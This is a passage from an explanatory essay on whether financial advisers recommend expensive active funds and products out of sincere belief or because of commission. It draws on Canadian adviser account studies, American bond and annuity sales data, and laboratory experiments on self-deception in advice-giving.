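|---|---|---|
| Cost of funds bought, compared with others of the same type | 46th percentile | 46th percentile |
| Average expense ratio of funds bought | 2.47% | 2.33% |
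| Share in active funds | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Average rank of funds bought, by past year's return | 63rd percentile | 58th percentile |
| Yearly turnover | 35% | 53% |

The expense ratio fell because former advisers bought more bond funds, not because they looked for cheaper funds of the same type. They chased returns a little less and diversified slightly better. But they barely moved into index funds, as someone who had only pretended to believe in the advice would surely have done. They also traded more than before, although they no longer had clients to encourage. This increase is also hard to reconcile with the theory that advisers had been trading in their own accounts to earn commission.

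This is the most persuasive of the four tests, but all its figures except turnover come from between 168 and 195 advisers rather than the full group of more than 400, presumably because many former advisers bought too little to measure. The fees and past returns cover only newly bought funds, so penalties for selling old ones cannot explain them. A more serious worry is that a former adviser's account may have passed to a colleague, who then recommended funds as they would to any other client. The former adviser would still have had to agree, but that is weaker evidence of belief than choosing the fund unprompted. Anyone who left the industry and moved everything to a cheap online broker would also have disappeared from the data.

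At most, the test shows that the advisers' conduct did not depend on having clients. A belief that began as self-deception could also persist after they left the job.

#### When advisers had more of their own money at stake

Buying the investments they recommend just to persuade clients costs an adviser more if their own portfolio is large, and earns them less if they have little client money. Advisers whose own accounts are large compared with their clients' should therefore be more tempted to invest their own money sensibly, even if it means investing differently from their clients.

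To test this, Linnainmaa and colleagues ranked advisers from 0 to 1 by the size of their own account relative to their clients' assets. They then estimated how closely clients' habits followed the adviser's at each rank. For return chasing, the result was

strength of the match = 0.11 + 0.25 × rank.

When two advisers with relatively tiny accounts differ by 10 percentile points in their own purchases, their clients' purchases differ by about 1.1 points. For two advisers with relatively large accounts, the clients' difference is about 3.6 points. The match was therefore closer among advisers with more to lose, the opposite of what we would expect if advisers' own purchases were for show. This pattern was statistically clear for return chasing and for how expensive funds were for their type, weaker for diversification, and too uncertain to establish for turnover or the use of active funds.

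Measurement error may explain this result. Advisers with small accounts make few purchases, which are a poor guide to their habits, so the measured match is weaker than the true one. This problem shrinks as accounts grow. The test therefore does not support the theory that advisers' own purchases are for show, but it is not strong evidence against it.

#### If advisers had copied their clients

If advisers owned bad funds only to persuade clients to buy them, they would have no reason to own any bad fund that their clients don't hold. The rest of their money should be in good investments, so their portfolios should do at least as well as their clients'.

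Linnainmaa and colleagues calculated what advisers would have earned by holding exact copies of their clients' portfolios, with the same exit penalties but receiving the commission themselves. Their net alpha would have been −2.26% a year instead of −3.01%, a gain of 0.75 percentage points, or about $840 a year on the average account. With two simpler risk adjustments, the gain is about one percentage point.

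Fees accounted for only about 0.04 points of the 0.60-point gap between the two groups' returns after expense ratios. The rest came from the types of fund that advisers favoured and the particular funds they chose within each type. Some of that could be bad luck, if the investment fashions advisers followed happened to do poorly that decade. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that advisers were not quietly keeping better investments for themselves. It does not rule out the possibility that some advisers bought a few funds for show and gambled badly with the rest of their money.

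#### Before they became advisers

The data also include people who were clients of the dealers before they became advisers. Some may have already worked there in another job, such as clerk. If advisers adopted their investing habits to help them sell, or learned them from the firm, their investing should have changed when they started advising.

The advisers' own investing changed very little between the two periods. In both, the funds they bought ranked between the 63rd and 67th percentile for past returns, and between the 45th and 48th for cost among funds of the same type. About 99% of their money was in active funds throughout. These comparisons cover about 135 to 210 people, depending on the measure. A larger group, followed for up to ten years from the start of their careers, showed no trend in return chasing, diversification or fees. Turnover fell, but apparently only because the advisers'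 accounts grew.

The test shows that these advisers' investing habits came before the commission, but it is weaker evidence that they brought a belief in active funds to the job. The same study shows that what clients buy depends heavily on who advises them. Future advisers who were still clients presumably had advisers too, so their purchases in that period may reflect those advisers' views rather than their own.

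The data also cover an unusual group. People who already invested in index funds through a bank or an online broker would not have been clients of these dealers, so the data cannot show whether any of them changed their minds when they joined. Their absence is consistent with selection, a possibility Linnainmaa and colleagues raise in a 2016 draft. Linnainmaa also told Rational Reminder that people who enter the industry may think it is fairly easy to beat the market.

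### What the accounts leave out

Together, the tests make it unlikely that most of these advisers secretly preferred index funds. They are weaker evidence that pay had no influence on how advisers invested their own money, because advisers earn commission on their own accounts too. An adviser who put $10,000 into the back-end load fund from the earlier example would get back about $660 in commission, out of the roughly $1,680 the fund charges over seven years. Index funds that pay little or no commission offer no comparable discount. The discount is too small to make the funds advisers sell a good deal, since the advisers' net alpha of −3% already includes it, but it could lead an adviser with no strong opinion to buy them.

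About a quarter of the advisers, 1,131 out of 4,407, had no account at their dealer. Most of these were beginners. Only 44% of advisers who never had more than five clients had an account, compared with 91% of those who went on to have more than 50. The missing accounts therefore matter little for the average client. They matter more for judging sincerity, because an adviser who didn't believe in the advice might well have invested elsewhere, and would then be among the 9% of advisers with more than 50 clients who had no account.

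The data also leave out anything the advisers held away from the dealer. About 77% of them reported a net worth of more than $200,000, yet half had less than $51,000 at the dealer. Much of the difference must be housing, but some of it was probably in bank accounts, individual shares or funds held elsewhere. An adviser could have had $50,000 in expensive funds at the dealer and $150,000 in an index fund at a bank, and the data would show only the $50,000. Nothing suggests that this was common, and the advisers' enthusiasm for risky and expensive funds in their visible accounts makes it less likely.

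The results also come from only two firms, in one country, in a period that ended in 2013. The 2016 draft included a third dealer and had 4,733 advisers with accounts. Its results were nearly the same, with 1.1% of advisers' money and 1.4% of clients' money in passive funds. This makes it less likely that the findings depend on the choice of firms, but the samples overlap, so the draft is not an independent replication. An adviser who owned no index funds in 2005, when few Canadians did, may also never have thought about them. The same portfolio today would suggest a more deliberate choice.

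Linnainmaa and colleagues recognise that advisers may be overconfident about their ability to pick good funds, or may not know that they could do better by investing passively. The account records don't show which mistake an adviser is making. The advice is sincere either way, but an adviser who has never considered passive investing might change their mind after one good conversation, while an overconfident one might not.

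Five Canadian financial institutions helped fund the research. They gave data and C$55,000 to Western University, where Previtero then worked, under agreements that kept the data confidential. Linnainmaa is a partner at one investment manager and a consultant to another, and declares no financial interest in the results. The finding that advisers mean well is convenient for firms facing a ban on commission, but those firms would have little reason to pay for the finding that advisers lose 3% a year. The confidentiality is probably a bigger problem than the funding, because other researchers cannot easily check the analysis.

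### How far the study goes against conflicts of interest

The study's findings are compatible with both mistaken beliefs and conflicts of interest, although its title and abstract contrast the two. In the 2016 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues describe mistaken belief as an alternative explanation that need not rule out conflicts of interest. The abstract of the 2015 draft reports that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. Linnainmaa also accepted on the podcast that conflicts could contribute and that some people undoubtedly exploit the system.

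The conflict of interest may also lie with the firm rather than the adviser. A dealer that wants to sell expensive funds can hire advisers who believe in them, and believers may be better at selling. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise this possibility in the 2018 draft but doubt that it applies to the two dealers, which checked little beyond an applicant's licence. They suggest that selection happened through the market instead. Advisers with more than 100 clients had a 99% chance of being in business a year later, compared with 81% for those with five or fewer. Advisers who recommended only funds that paid little commission would presumably have found it harder to make a living, even with many clients.

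Reuter and Schoar (2024), in their research review *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, accept the Canadian study as evidence of mistaken beliefs. (Schoar was one of the researchers behind the Boston undercover visits.) They add that clients' poor returns are also consistent with conflicts of interest, and that mistaken beliefs would help explain why advisers so seldom correct their clients' errors. They compare the Canadian result with the follow-up survey of 32 Indian life insurance agents, who probably held mistaken views themselves about the relative value of whole life and term insurance. The survey was small, but it also suggests mistaken beliefs, in a market where the better product was much easier to identify.

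### Surveys in other countries

No one appears to have repeated the study with advisers' personal account records from another country. The closest evidence comes from surveys of what advisers own or believe and what they would recommend.

In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024), Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues report an experiment they ran in Germany in 2015. They wrote to 10,000 independent advisers, of whom 424 completed the survey, and recruited 450 members of the public who could answer three simple questions about finance. Each participant read about five fictional investors and said how much of each one's retirement savings should go into risky assets. Nobody's pay depended on the answers. Among both advisers and the public, those who took more risk with their own money recommended more risk to others, even after the researchers allowed for differences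 in age, risk tolerance and expectations about returns.

The result for the public suggests that people tend to recommend what they do themselves, whether or not they sell investments for a living, so at least some of the resemblance between Canadian advisers and their clients may be unrelated to commission. But the German survey is weaker evidence than account records, because advisers described their own portfolios, only about 4% of those contacted finished the survey, and the question was about risk rather than cost. An adviser who recommends putting 80% into shares could mean either an index fund or an expensive active fund.

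Rumpf and colleagues also summarise a 2022 survey of highly qualified Canadian advisers by d'Astous and colleagues. Advisers were more likely to recommend products that they or their spouses owned, or that they had a licence to sell. Their recommendations also varied with how they were paid.

A more recent American survey gives less support to the idea that advisers' beliefs shape their advice. *What Stock Allocations Do Advisors Suggest and Does It Impact Clients?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports a mid-2024 survey of 400 advisers. For a retired couple aged 65 with a moderate tolerance for risk, they recommended an average of 48% in shares, but individual answers varied widely. Advisers who received more of their pay as a percentage of clients' assets recommended more shares. Their recommendations did not noticeably depend on how risky they thought shares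 were or how much more they expected shares to earn than bonds.

If advisers simply recommended what they believed in, their views about shares should have affected their recommendations. But the evidence calls for caution, because advisers partly choose how they are paid, so those who charge a percentage of assets may differ in other ways. The survey also measured their sense of risk with a single rating from 1 to 7. The average recommendation was close to that of a standard retirement fund, which makes this a poor example of bad advice. Commission can also pay an adviser more for one fund than for another of the same value, whereas a fee on assets does not. Because the survey compared different advisers under different pay, it cannot show what any of them would have recommended if their own pay had changed.

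## Whether advice changes when the commission changes

Suppose an adviser recommends a Canadian share fund in June because they believe it is right for the client. If only the adviser's commission has changed by July, the recommendation should be the same. So if beliefs unrelated to pay fully explained costly advice, a change in pay alone would not change the advice. If the advice did change, that would show that pay matters, though not whether the adviser noticed its influence. Unchanged advice would be weaker evidence that pay doesn't matter, because a belief that pay created years ago may persist after the pay changes.

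In the 2015 draft of their Canadian study, Linnainmaa and colleagues found movement of this kind just when clients became free to sell.

### The 84th month

The deferred sales charge on a back-end load fund usually ends after 84 months. The client's needs are the same as the month before, but the adviser can now earn a new upfront commission or a higher trailing commission by moving the client to another fund.

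Linnainmaa and colleagues calculated how likely clients who still held a fund were to sell it in each month after buying it. The monthly probability was usually between 1% and 2% for both front-end and back-end load funds, but for back-end load funds it jumped at exactly 84 months.

The jump alone proves little, because a client who wanted to sell in year six would sensibly wait for the penalty to end, so where the money went next is better evidence.

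| | At the 84th month | In other months |
|---|---|---|
| Client who sells buys another fund | 88.5% | 70.9% |
| If so, the new fund is of the same type | 87.6% | 37.5% |
| All sales followed by a fund of the same type | About 78% | About 27% |

Clients who sold in the 84th month were more likely than usual to reinvest, which suggests that they had not been waiting to get at their cash. Most of those who reinvested bought much the same kind of investment as before, so they probably had not been waiting to rebalance, say from shares to bonds, either. The comparison sorts funds into 54 fairly narrow types, such as Asia-Pacific shares or small and medium-sized American companies.

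One remaining innocent explanation is that an adviser who chases returns might have spotted a more successful fund of the same type in year five and waited two years to spare the client the penalty. But if penalties had been holding back many such trades, clients should have sold back-end load funds less often than front-end ones during the first seven years. The monthly rates for both were between 1% and 2%, though that range is wide enough to hide a real difference. The draft does not report whether the new funds had better recent returns than the old ones, which would help test this explanation.

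Advisers did not take every opportunity to earn more. Only 17.7% of the switches at the 84th month went into another fund with a deferred sales charge, compared with 78% of earlier switches, although a Canadian newspaper had warned readers in 2011 that salespeople would put them straight into another back-end load fund and start the seven years again. Most advisers seem to have preferred the front-end version, which often doubled their trailing commission and left the client free to sell, even though another back-end load fund would have paid the adviser more over the next seven years. Advisers may have had scruples about locking clients in again, or clients may have refused. An adviser who expected to keep the client for more than ten years would also earn more from the front-end version.

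The switches harm clients less than the pattern might suggest. Linnainmaa and colleagues argue that clients end up worse off because they ultimately finance every payment in the system. But they concede that the direct harm is limited to extra tax on sales outside retirement accounts and, in some cases, another seven years of penalties. The concession is closer to the truth for an individual client, because if the old and new funds have the same expense ratio, the adviser's higher trailing commission comes out of the fund company's share.

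Canada's ban on new back-end purchases will remove this temptation once the last of the old penalties expire, around 2029.

### What the adviser's pay predicts

The 2015 draft also compares pay with belief as explanations for why some advisers' clients invest differently from others'. For each adviser, Linnainmaa and colleagues divided the loads and commissions that clients generated, before the dealer's cut, by the clients' assets. The result was less than 1.1% a year for half of the 4,700 long-serving advisers and more than 3% for a tenth. The researchers sorted advisers into five groups by this measure and tested how well the groups predicted clients' habits, then added the adviser's own habits to the prediction.

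| Clients' habit | Variation explained by adviser's pay | Variation explained by pay and adviser's own habit |
|---|---|---|
| Return chasing | 0.4% | 11.2% |
| Use of active funds | 0.4% | 22.5% |
| Turnover in retirement accounts | 1.7% | 7.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the draft's text, but its results table gives 17.5% for the same calculation. Either way, an adviser's own return chasing predicts clients' return chasing far better than the adviser's pay does. Clients of the best-paid fifth of advisers bought funds that ranked only about 2 percentile points higher on past returns than clients of the worst-paid fifth did. The best-paid advisers' clients also held slightly less of their money in active funds. They traded more, with turnover about 10 percentage points higher in retirement accounts, but that difference is hard to interpret because trading itself generates commission.

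The comparison of advisers by Linnainmaa and colleagues can't support their conclusion that most advisers probably give bad advice because they believe in it and not because of conflicts of interest. It explains why advisers differ from one another, and these advisers nearly all worked for commission. If commission pushed them all towards active funds by the same amount, it would explain none of the variation between them, however large the push. The measure of pay is also a poor measure of temptation, because an adviser with many new clients collects more in upfront commissions than an equally greedy colleague with long-standing clients. And advisers' habits may partly result from years of commission, in which case some of the influence attributed to belief belongs to pay.

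The 2018 draft omits both the jump at 84 months and the comparison of pay with belief, without explanation. The abstract of the published article doesn't mention them either. Linnainmaa and colleagues may have wanted a shorter paper about advisers' own accounts, but results that researchers leave out deserve some caution, particularly when the data are confidential. This is less of a problem for American studies of other products, which rely on payments that companies must disclose to regulators.

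### Two bonds with the same risk

The clearest of these studies concerns reverse convertibles, bonds that pay a high fixed rate of interest but may repay the investor in a company's shares if their price falls too far. Egan (2014), in *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, found that banks often issued two of these bonds at the same time and price, with identical risks but different interest rates. Brokers usually earned a higher commission on the bond with the lower rate.

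JPMorgan Chase issued one such pair of bonds on June 30, 2008. Both lasted a year and depended on Microsoft's share price. If the price ever closed below $22.68, the investor would receive 35.27 Microsoft shares instead of cash for every $1,000 invested, up to a value of $1,000.

| On $10,000 invested | Better bond | Worse bond |
|---|---|---|
| Interest over the year | $1,125 | $900 |
| Broker's commission | $215 | $309 |

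The worse bond cost the investor $225 to earn the broker an extra $94. Investors bought more than ten times as much of it.

Egan found over a hundred bonds in such pairs among those issued in the United States between 2008 and 2012. When both versions were available, investors bought 16% more of the worse one in total, so the Microsoft pair was an extreme case. On average, the worse version paid brokers 1.12 percentage points more, while the better one would have earned investors 1.6 percentage points more after adjusting for risk. In the published version of the paper, *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (2019), Egan puts the typical commission on the worse bond at twice that on the better one.

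These pairs remove the usual room for honest disagreement. A broker might sincerely believe that Microsoft's shares would hold up, or that savers should accept some risk for a higher income. But those beliefs support either bond equally, so they don't justify choosing the one that pays 9% over the one that pays 11.25%.

Sales totals do not show whether each broker knew about both bonds, so some may have recommended the worse one in good faith because they did not know about the better one. But if brokers and investors were finding bonds at random, investors should have bought at least as much of the better version, since anyone who saw both would choose it. Egan's explanation is that commission influences which bonds brokers show to clients, who then have to spend time and effort to find anything better. In his model of the market, giving brokers the same interests as their clients would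 raise investors' returns by 0.8 percentage points. Clients would still have to search, because even a broker with no conflict of interest may not offer the best bond first.

### Mutual funds that pay brokers more

Mutual funds are harder to compare than twin bonds because they differ in many ways that a broker might honestly care about. Christoffersen, Evans and Musto (2013), in *What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?*, partly overcame this difficulty by using American funds' regulatory filings from 1993 to 2009. The filings report how much new money each fund attracted, the total load clients paid, and how much of that load went to the broker.

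Funds can charge clients the same load but pass different amounts of it to brokers, which makes it possible to separate the client's costs from the broker's pay. Suppose two funds both charge clients a 5% load, but one passes 4% to the broker and the other only 3%. The client pays the same for either, so price can't easily explain any extra sales of the first fund. Christoffersen and colleagues found that funds attracted more new money when they paid brokers more of the load.

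The effect was stronger for brokers with no ties to the fund company. These independent brokers have more competing payments to choose between than "captive" brokers, who mainly sell one company's funds.

Funds that pay brokers well might also be better funds, or spend more on advertising. But funds that paid brokers more of the load later performed worse, again especially when the brokers were independent, which counts against their being better funds. Advertising is harder to rule out, and data on whole funds cannot show what any individual broker told a client.

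Fund managers also pay brokers through revenue sharing, typically 0.25% of the investment at the start and 0.05% a year while the client stays. These payments brought in new money too, but did not predict worse performance once the researchers allowed for loads. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that the yearly payment gives brokers a stake in how the fund performs. But the stake is tiny. On $10,000, the broker's side receives $5 a year, which falls by only 50 cents if the fund loses a tenth of its value. Brokers probably have a stronger incentive to keep the client invested, so that the payments continue, than to seek a higher return.

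Payments to the firm can also influence advice. Edward Jones, a large American broker, could sell funds from more than 240 companies, but 95% of its fund sales came from seven preferred groups, which paid it $82 million in revenue sharing. In 2004 it paid a $75 million fine. Advisers at a firm like that might sincerely recommend the funds they know best without asking why they know those funds best.

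Alpha Architect's *Conflict of Interest in Mutual Fund Sales* (2020) describes a follow-up study that extends the data to 2017. Unusually high payments to brokers attracted new money throughout the period.

### Annuities and the fiduciary rule

In April 2015, the US Department of Labor proposed to make brokers put clients' interests first when advising on retirement accounts. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) used the proposal to study variable annuities in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*. Variable annuities are insurance contracts for retirement savings whose value depends on how the underlying investments perform. Insurers generally pay brokers more for selling more expensive annuities. Egan and colleagues estimate that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

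After the proposal, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. Total variable annuity sales fell by only 19% in the year to early 2016, from $32 billion a quarter to $26 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*.

Sales fell before the Department issued the final rule in April 2016, and a federal appeals court threw the rule out in 2018. Commissions were still legal throughout, and brokers had learned nothing new about the annuities. The prospect of having to justify a sale as best for the client was apparently enough to halve sales of the most expensive products. Similarly, Indian insurance agents dropped unit-linked policies once they had to disclose the commission.

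This suggests that sincere belief was not enough to keep many of these sales going once they became riskier for the seller. It does not mean that half the earlier sales were dishonest. A broker who sincerely liked an expensive annuity might still avoid it for fear of a lawsuit, a cautious firm might withdraw it whatever its brokers thought, and insurers could have changed what they offered. Egan and colleagues estimate that investors were better off overall, so the rule did more than frighten brokers away from useful products.

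### If commission ended altogether

Brokers could still earn commission on the annuities they continued to sell, so those sales can't show whether they would keep giving the same advice without commission. A national ban is a better test. Linnainmaa and colleagues note in the published article that Australia banned commissions on investment advice under a reform that took effect in 2012, and that the United Kingdom did so in 2013.

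After a commission ban, the average recommendation could improve even if no adviser changed their mind. Some clients will stop taking advice when they have to pay for it directly, and some advisers will leave because they can't charge enough. To find out whether advisers changed their advice, researchers would have to follow the same advisers before and after the ban and compare what they recommended to similar clients.

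Linnainmaa and colleagues predicted in 2015 that advisers who switched from commission to fees would keep recommending expensive active funds. Their best evidence is that former advisers kept buying such funds for themselves after they no longer had clients. This makes the prediction plausible, but it shows only what people buy for themselves after leaving the job. An adviser who stays has to justify a fee to clients every year and might find cheap index funds a useful selling point. On the other hand, laboratory evidence suggests that a bias can persist after the bonus that produced it is removed.

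A commission ban takes away the extra pay for choosing an active fund, but an adviser who wanted to keep recommending the same funds would have little trouble doing so. Canadian fund companies already offered versions that paid no commission, known as F-class funds, for advisers who charged clients directly.

Such advice would matter a great deal to clients if it persisted. The US Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that ending conflicts of interest would raise returns on retirement accounts by about one percentage point a year. In their 2018 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues calculate that the funds Canadian advisers recommended trailed passive benchmarks by 2.3% a year even before commissions, so clients would still have done badly if their advisers had worked for nothing but recommended the same funds.

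### Sincere about the fund, paid for the switch

The evidence that advisers believe in active funds and the evidence that commission changes their advice mostly concern different decisions. An adviser may be convinced that good fund managers beat the market, and may put their own retirement savings in active funds. But this belief rarely determines which of three similar share funds the client should own, whether to buy the front-end or back-end version, or whether to switch this month or next year. Commission can determine those choices without the adviser recommending something they think is bad.

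In the 2015 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues report that when advisers bought the same fund as a client, they chose the same version only 45% of the time. Advisers held 46% of their own money in back-end load funds and 44% in front-end load funds, compared with 64% and 29% for clients. Advisers were therefore more often free to sell without a penalty.

Some of this difference is legitimate, because advisers receive commission on their own purchases and don't have to pay themselves a front-end load. The best version of a fund for an adviser may therefore not be the best for a client. But clients could often negotiate the front-end load to zero, which would have given them the same freedom to choose a version. The choice of version shows that advisers could believe in a fund as their clients did and still treat their clients' money differently from their own.

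Comparing the funds in advisers' and clients' accounts would not reveal this. It would also miss most of the effect at the 84th month, because a client whose adviser moves them from one Canadian share fund to another still owns Canadian share funds. The adviser's and client's accounts can look alike before and after the switch, even if the adviser's trailing commission was the only reason for it.

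Commissions can also influence advisers without their being aware of it. In 1967, Manuel Cohen, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that differences in pay might influence salespeople's judgment of funds "even subconsciously," as Christoffersen and colleagues recount. This is easy to imagine when a broker has twenty plausible funds to choose from and the one that pays the most commission comes to mind first, but much harder when a broker can see both Microsoft bonds and recommends the one that pays 9%.

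## How pay can produce sincere belief

Commission can fill a profession with sincere believers in two ways. One is self-deception, in which commission changes what advisers believe without their noticing why. The other is selection, in which it affects who becomes an adviser and who stays in the job, without changing anyone's beliefs. Researchers can study self-deception in the laboratory, where they decide who gets a commission. They can't assign careers at random, so the case for selection rests more on reasoning and on what the Canadian records show about who stays in business.

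### A bonus that kept working after it ended

Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, tested whether a single bonus could change what advisers later chose for themselves. Advisers saw three risky investments and knew the possible payoffs and odds of each, but their clients did not. The riskiest investment was a poor choice for almost everyone, since only a person who enjoys risk for its own sake should have preferred it. Some advisers were offered a small bonus for recommending it, and a control group was not. All the advisers then chose one of the three investments for themselves and advised a second client, with no bonus for anyone.

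*Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche's short summary of the experiment, reports how often advisers picked the riskiest investment.

| | Offered the bonus at first | Never offered a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended it to the first client | More than half | Almost none |
| Chose it for themselves | Almost three times the control group's rate | Slightly under 10% |
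| Recommended it to the second client | 30% | Almost none |

The revised paper's abstract describes the later effects as "up to six times" the control group's rate. Because so few people in the control group picked the riskiest investment, a handful more would have changed that ratio a lot, so the gaps in percentage points are a better guide. The bonus raised the share of advisers who chose the investment for themselves by somewhat under 20 percentage points, and the share who recommended it the second time by nearly 30.

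Many of the advisers took the bonus for giving a client advice that they would not have followed themselves. More than half of those offered it recommended the riskiest investment, but only a little over a quarter chose that investment for themselves. Perhaps one adviser in six, though, chose it because of a bonus that no longer existed. Anyone who saw only their later choices would have seen advisers who owned what they recommended and no sign of a payment.

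Chen and Gesche attribute this to advisers' wish to think well of themselves. An adviser who recommended the riskiest investment for a bonus, then picks a safer one when the bonus is gone, has shown that the bonus drove the first recommendation. Advisers can avoid that conclusion by deciding that the risky investment was a good choice all along. They then choose it for themselves and recommend it to the next client with a clear conscience.

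Other explanations could account for at least part of the result. The bonus gave advisers a reason to study the riskiest investment closely, and people sometimes come to like what they have spent time on. Some advisers may have repeated their first answer out of habit, or to look consistent to the experimenters rather than to themselves. The advisers probably did not take the bonus as a sign of quality, because they already knew the odds.

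### Learning about the commission first

If self-deception works by biasing a judgment as a person forms it, a commission should distort advice less when the adviser learns of it afterward. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) tested this with advisers who recommended one of two investments to a client. Some learned which investment paid a commission before they evaluated the two, and others learned only after they had privately evaluated both.

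| When the adviser learned of the commission | Recommended the investment that paid it |
|---|---|
| Before evaluating the investments | 61.2% |
| After evaluating them | 32.7% |
| There was no commission | 30.6% |

Advisers in the first two rows had the same information and could earn the same money by the time they gave their advice. Someone willing to knowingly give a client bad advice could have done so whether they heard about the commission first or afterwards. Yet the commission doubled recommendations of the investment that paid it when advisers heard about it first, and made almost no difference when they heard about it afterwards. Hearing about it first also changed what advisers believed about the investments and which one they preferred themselves.

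Commissions can shape an adviser's sincere opinion when a reasonable person could choose either of two investments. Suppose one investment has an even chance of paying $2 or $4, and another has an even chance of paying $1 or $7. The second pays $4 on average and the first $3, but a cautious client might still prefer the first because its worst outcome is better. An adviser who earns a commission on the first can focus on the $1 a client might get from the second, while one who earns a commission on the second can focus on the possible $7, and neither has to believe anything false about the odds.

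If the alternative instead has an even chance of paying $4 or $7, its worst outcome equals the first investment's best, so no attitude to risk could justify choosing the first. When Gneezy and colleagues made one option clearly worse in this way, the timing of the news no longer mattered. Advisers needed some justification to bias their advice, though a weak one was enough.

Self-deception explains the sale of some real products better than others. An American broker who could see both Microsoft bonds in 2008 could find no argument for the one that paid 9%, so self-deception is a poor explanation for recommending it. It is much easier for advisers to deceive themselves about active funds. Some of these funds do beat the market, past winners are easy to find, and clients can see a loss only by comparing their fund with one they never bought. Advisers also tend to be like the people who heard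 about the commission first, since anyone who joins a dealer firm soon learns what it pays for, often long before studying a particular fund.

### The self-image model

Both experiments fit a family of economic models of how people protect their opinion of themselves. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews these models. In its framework, people care what kind of person they are but do not know exactly, so they infer it partly from their own actions.

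A stripped-down version covers the adviser who took the bonus. Call the risky investment A and the safer one C. The adviser's satisfaction from choosing an investment *x* is

u(x) + s × I(x).

Here u(x) is how much the adviser likes the investment itself. I(x) is how likely the adviser thinks it is, after making that choice, that they are a person whose advice nobody can buy. The weight s is how much they care about being one. An adviser who has already recommended A will choose it again if

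s × [I(A) − I(C)] > u(C) − u(A).

The left side is the damage that switching to C does to the adviser's self-image, and the right side is what the adviser gives up by sticking with A. Suppose being certain of their own honesty would be worth $4 to the adviser. If choosing A would leave them 60% sure of it and choosing C only 10% sure, switching does $2 of damage. The adviser will stick with A if C is worth $1.50 more to them, and switch if C is worth $3 more. If A is a plainly bad investment, both sides of the inequality change. The adviser gives up more by sticking with it, and recommending it no longer supports their belief that they are honest, so I(A) falls.

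For an adviser with a retirement account, the right side is the cost the adviser notices. Funds don't send a bill for their fees, so an adviser could pay thousands of dollars to keep a flattering belief without noticing.

The model depends on people forgetting exactly why they acted. Bénabou and Henkel point out that people who remember this learn nothing new about themselves from looking back at the act. An adviser who clearly remembered recommending A for the bonus would gain no reassurance from choosing it again. It seems plausible that advisers forget their motives over a twenty-year career, but less plausible that participants forget theirs during a laboratory session, though motives are less clear than facts even at the time. The review also covers experiments in which people remember good news about their intelligence better than bad news, and their generous acts better than their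 selfish ones.

One extension of the model that applies to advisers concerns what people have built on a belief. In some versions, a good self-image is worth more to people who have more that depends on it, such as professional skills or social ties, and this makes them want to build up more of the same. Bénabou and Henkel call the result "escalating commitments". An adviser who concluded in their first month that active funds are a bad deal would have to give up little more than a sales pitch. For an adviser with twenty years of experience, the same conclusion would cast doubt on hundreds of recommendations to people they know and like.

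The other extension is that people find it easier to convince others of something they believe themselves, so sincere belief is useful to anyone who sells for a living. Bénabou and Henkel quote Hannah Arendt's remark that "the deceivers began by deceiving themselves."

### Not looking

People can also protect a belief by never testing it. In the standard experiment, run by Dana, Weber and Kuang in 2007, participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. Their choice also determined whether another person received $1 or $5. Participants did not know which option was better for that person, but could find out for free by clicking a button. In a separate group that knew from the start that taking the $6 would cost the other person $4, 74% took the $5. When participants had to click to find out, 44% did not, and most of those who didn't click took the $6. Bénabou and Henkel report that many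 later studies have found the same pattern. Across 22 of them, with 6,531 participants, 40% avoided the information.

An adviser who has never compared the returns of active and index funds resembles a participant who did not click, but the resemblance is weaker evidence of self-deception than it seems. When Exley and Kessler repeated the experiment with the $6 or $5 going to a third person, participants had no selfish reason to stay ignorant, yet many still didn't click. They concluded that self-image explained only 19% to 34% of the avoidance, which leaves most of it to be explained by inattention, confusion or other motives. In a variation by Grossman, avoidance almost vanished when people had to actively choose to remain uninformed.

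That last result may matter most for advisers, since few of them have to refuse to read about index funds. An adviser whose firm, colleagues and fund salespeople all talk about active funds can stay uninformed without choosing to. Commission can be the reason nobody around them mentions index funds, even if it plays no part in the adviser's own motives.

### Choosing to know the pay first

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, extended the timing experiment by letting advisers choose the order. In a series of online experiments, 9,323 people acted as advisers, including some who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. Each adviser recommended one of two products, each an urn of five balls. The client would draw one ball from the product they chose and receive its value.

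| Product | Balls worth $2 | Balls worth nothing | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | $1.20 |
| B, if its quality is high | 4 | 1 | $1.60 |
| B, if its quality is low | 2 | 3 | $0.80 |

B was equally likely to be of high or low quality, so without further information the two products were worth the same. The adviser then saw one ball drawn from B. A $2 ball raised the chance that B was of high quality from a half to two-thirds, making B worth $1.33 on average. An empty ball lowered it to a quarter, making B worth $1.00 on average. The adviser earned 15 cents for recommending whichever product carried the commission. An adviser who saw an empty ball and had a commission on B could gain 15 cents by recommending B, which would cost the client 20 cents on average.

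When the researchers set the order themselves, the earlier finding held up. Advisers who saw the ball first gave better advice than those who learned of the commission first when the ball and the commission pointed to different products. When the commission was on the better product, the order made no difference.

When choosing the order was free, 55% of the professionals and 45% of the other participants asked to see the ball before learning about their commission. When choosing carried a charge, 30% of advisers paid to see the ball first and 41% paid to learn about their commission first. People who behaved more ethically in a separate task were more likely to want to see the ball first, so curiosity about their pay does not fully explain the choice.

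The researchers then gave advisers the order they had asked for only 75% of the time, to separate the effect of the order from differences between the people who chose each order. Among advisers who got their choice, those who had asked to learn their commission first recommended the product that paid it against the client's interest about 20 percentage points more often than those who had asked to see the ball first. This gap disappeared among advisers who did not get their choice, and those who had asked to learn their commission first gave better advice when they had to see the ball first.

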